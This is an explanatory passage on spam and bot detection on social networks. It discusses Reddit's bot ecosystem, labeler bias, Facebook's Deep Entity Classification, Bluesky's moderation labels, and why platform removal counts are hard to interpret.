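Several of these collections contain spam accounts, so results on them are direct evidence about spam detection. Others contain political accounts, paid followers or harmless automated art projects. High accuracy on these shows that a classifier can recognise a certain kind of automation, but not that it can detect spam.

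Many bots on Reddit are not spammers. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,389 accounts that Reddit users had identified as bots by replying "good bot" or "bad bot" to them. It sorted the accounts into 18 types, including moderators, utilities that answer a command, and bots for gaming or anime communities. Most of the votes were "good bot".

Many of these accounts would score badly on spam-detection features because they post constantly, reply to strangers and repeat themselves. But users welcome them, often because they summoned them. A classifier trained to treat automation as spam would remove much of what holds these communities together. Reddit's official moderation bot alone has posted more than 600 million comments.

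The collection gives little evidence about spam bots. Sun and colleagues kept only accounts with at least ten votes, and they acknowledge that covert bots may delete their accounts before receiving that many. Their finding that the number of active bots declined from early 2022 therefore applies to bots that users noticed and mostly liked, and is not evidence that spam on Reddit fell.

Bot data also leaves out spam that people send by hand. Many of the reply spammers Uehara and Murayama found on X may have been people, and even a perfect bot detector would have missed those people.

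### Who gets flagged by mistake

Honest new users, very active users, people who follow many news accounts and people who post about one subject all resemble spammers on some feature. The people who label the training data also add biases. Hays and colleagues cite two experiments in which people tended to judge accounts to be bots when they disagreed with the accounts' politics. If labelers do the same, a classifier can learn to treat a political opinion as a sign of automation.

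Such mistakes also spread into research, because scholars often use a bot detector to clean their data before studying something else. If the detector removes people who rarely like tweets, for example, later findings will describe the more engaged users who remain. Hays and colleagues also cite work in which three public detectors disagreed substantially about the same accounts, and work in which one detector's classification of an account changed over time.

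Error rates probably differ between languages, though most of the evidence concerns missed spam. El-Mawass and Alaboodi took 5,000 Arabic spam tweets with links, followed each link to its final page and checked it with Google Safe Browsing, a widely used list of dangerous sites. The service flagged none of the pages. Many may have been harmless advertising, which the service does not list, or the service may have covered Arabic sites poorly. Either way, a researcher who used it to label spam would have missed all of these tweets.

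Spam-word lists also become outdated. El-Mawass and Alaboodi found no Arabic list, so they built one from their own labelled tweets. They warn that such a list is of little use beyond the period it came from.

Checking a random sample of legitimate accounts in each language would show whether a classifier wrongly flags speakers of one language more than another. Comparing the share of accounts flagged in each language is not enough, because spam may be more common in some languages. Checking legitimate accounts matters most for languages with few legitimate examples in the training data, because the classifier then has little basis for telling an unfamiliar writing style from a suspicious one.

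### Inside Facebook's classifier

Platforms have advantages over outside researchers, including fresh labels, private signals and complete friend lists. Xu, Goossen and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Entity Classification*, describe how Facebook used them to find abusive accounts that had slipped past its other systems. The term covers more than spam, but spam accounts are among the targets. The system works in four steps:

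1. It takes an account and finds what the account is connected to, such as friends and groups, and then what those are connected to in turn.
2. It computes features for these neighbours and summarises them, for example by taking an average. An account with 40 friends might get one feature for the average age of the friends' accounts and another for the average number of groups that the friends' own friends have joined.
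3. It trains a neural network on these summaries with a very large number of rough labels, which come from automated methods and contain many mistakes. The network learns several kinds of abuse at once.
4. It trains a second model on what the network has learned, this time with a small number of careful labels from human reviewers.

The model is trained in two rounds because good labels are scarce. Summaries of neighbours produce thousands of features per account, and a model with that many inputs needs far more examples than people can review. Training on rough labels first teaches the network which combinations of features tend to matter, and training on careful labels then corrects the errors it picked up.

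Like the network features of Chao Yang and colleagues, the summaries are meant to be hard to evade because a spammer can quickly fill in a profile but has little control over how old a friend's account is or how that friend's friends behave. The summaries protect less well if real people accept the spammer's requests, since those people's ordinary neighbourhoods then make the spammer look legitimate. They should also help less with hijacked accounts, whose friends are all genuine.

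Facebook ran the system continuously on all its accounts and estimated that it reduced the number of abusive accounts that got past the company's other methods by 27%, leaving nearly three-quarters of them. This estimate is more useful than accuracy on a test set because it describes the effect on the live network, where spammers were free to respond. Nobody outside Facebook can repeat it, because it comes from the company's own labels and data.

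### Bluesky's labels in public

Bluesky, a smaller network that resembles Twitter, publishes a running record of its moderation decisions. Its default moderation service attaches labels such as "spam" or "rude" to posts and accounts. The app then hides the post, shows a warning or does nothing, depending on the label and the user's settings. It hides posts labelled as spam unless the user chooses otherwise. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) collected the labels for all of 2025 and retrieved 10.7 million of the labelled posts.

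| Spam-labelled posts that Singh and colleagues retrieved | |
|---|---|
| Number | 78,077 |
| Replies to other posts | 99% |
| Text with no image, video, quoted post or link preview | 58% |
| Median time from post to label | 1.7 seconds |
| Time by which 95% had a label | 12.2 seconds |

Labels applied in under two seconds must be automatic. The service can base them on the text, the post being answered and the author's history, but not on replies or reports, which don't exist yet. Labels that need more judgement took much longer, with a median of 8.4 days for "rude".

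Singh and colleagues could not retrieve most of the posts that Bluesky had labelled as spam, because the posts or the accounts behind them no longer existed. The 78,077 posts they did retrieve may differ a good deal from the rest, since accounts that were obviously selling something had probably already gone. When the researchers grouped the retrieved posts by content, the largest themes were appeals for humanitarian aid and protest against authoritarian governments. Some of these posts may be scams, because fraudsters pose as charities. Others may come from real people who asked for help under many strangers' posts, which a classifier cannot distinguish from a scam.

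When Bluesky withdrew a mistaken spam label, the median gap between the post and the withdrawal was about a month and a half. For a reply, that is long after the conversation has ended. The number of withdrawals can't be used to calculate the false positive rate, because many people never notice a label or never appeal.

Singh and colleagues also tested the accuracy of the service's labels, but on nine kinds of harmful content that did not include spam. Their reviewers agreed with 83.7% of the labels. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, the reviewers found 27 harmful ones, of which Bluesky had labelled six, or 22%. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 42%. These figures cannot be used to estimate the detection rate for spam, because spam detection follows a separate and much faster process.

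One of Singh and colleagues' findings about images probably applies more widely. Bluesky's rules label images by comparing a classifier's scores with fixed thresholds, and the study found 36 harmful images that these rules had missed. In 22 cases the classifier's score was fairly high but below the threshold. In the other 14, the classifier had given a high score in a category that no rule used. Testing the classifier alone would have missed these failures, because they arose when the rules turned scores into labels.

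### What removal counts leave out

Large platforms publish far bigger numbers than researchers can collect, such as the 800 million accounts that X said it suspended in 2024. Such counts are difficult to interpret because they depend on how much spam there was to begin with. In this made-up example, removals rise by two-thirds while the spam left online grows fivefold:

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
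|---|---|---|
| Spam posts | 100 million | 200 million |
| Removed | 90 million | 150 million |
| Left online | 10 million | 50 million |
| Detection rate | 90% | 75% |

A company that published only the second row could present the change as progress. Spammers who open a new account after each suspension also inflate the count of suspended accounts. Most of the suspended Twitter accounts that Thomas studied had lasted less than a day, so a few persistent spammers could be responsible for many suspensions. The totals also include legitimate users whom the platform suspended by mistake, unless it subtracts successful appeals.

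A better measure is the share of spam or fake accounts that remain, which a platform can estimate by reviewing a random sample. Meta, for example, estimates that fake accounts make up about 5% of Facebook's daily active people. Such estimates depend on the definition used and on who reviews the sample. Twitter told investors that bots made up less than 5% of the users it could earn money from, but Elon Musk, then negotiating to buy the company, said the real figure was much higher. Cresci cites an outside estimate of 15% of active accounts in 2017.

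The last two figures may both be honest. An outside researcher who runs a classifier on a sample of accounts will flag a share of

flagged share = *sD* + (1 − *s*)*F*

where *s* is the true share of bots, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false positive rate. If 5% of accounts are bots, and the classifier catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of people, it flags 13.5% of all accounts, most of them human. To correct the estimate, the researcher would need to know *D* and *F* on that platform at that time, and the transfer tests by Hays and colleagues suggest that values measured on a public collection would be badly wrong.

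Outside researchers have also lost much of the access that the early studies relied on. Reddit began charging for its programming interface in July 2023, and Sun and colleagues worked from an archive of old posts. Hays and colleagues left out two bot collections that survived only as lists of account numbers, because too much time had passed to fetch the accounts again. The European Commission fined X in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

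European law also requires platforms to file a reason for each moderation decision in a public database. Singh and colleagues note that the most common entry is "Other violation of provider's terms and services", which does not show whether the platform removed spam or whether its decision was correct. Bluesky is more open, but it publishes its labels without the methods behind them, so an outsider can see that Bluesky took 1.7 seconds to judge a reply as spam but not which features it used.
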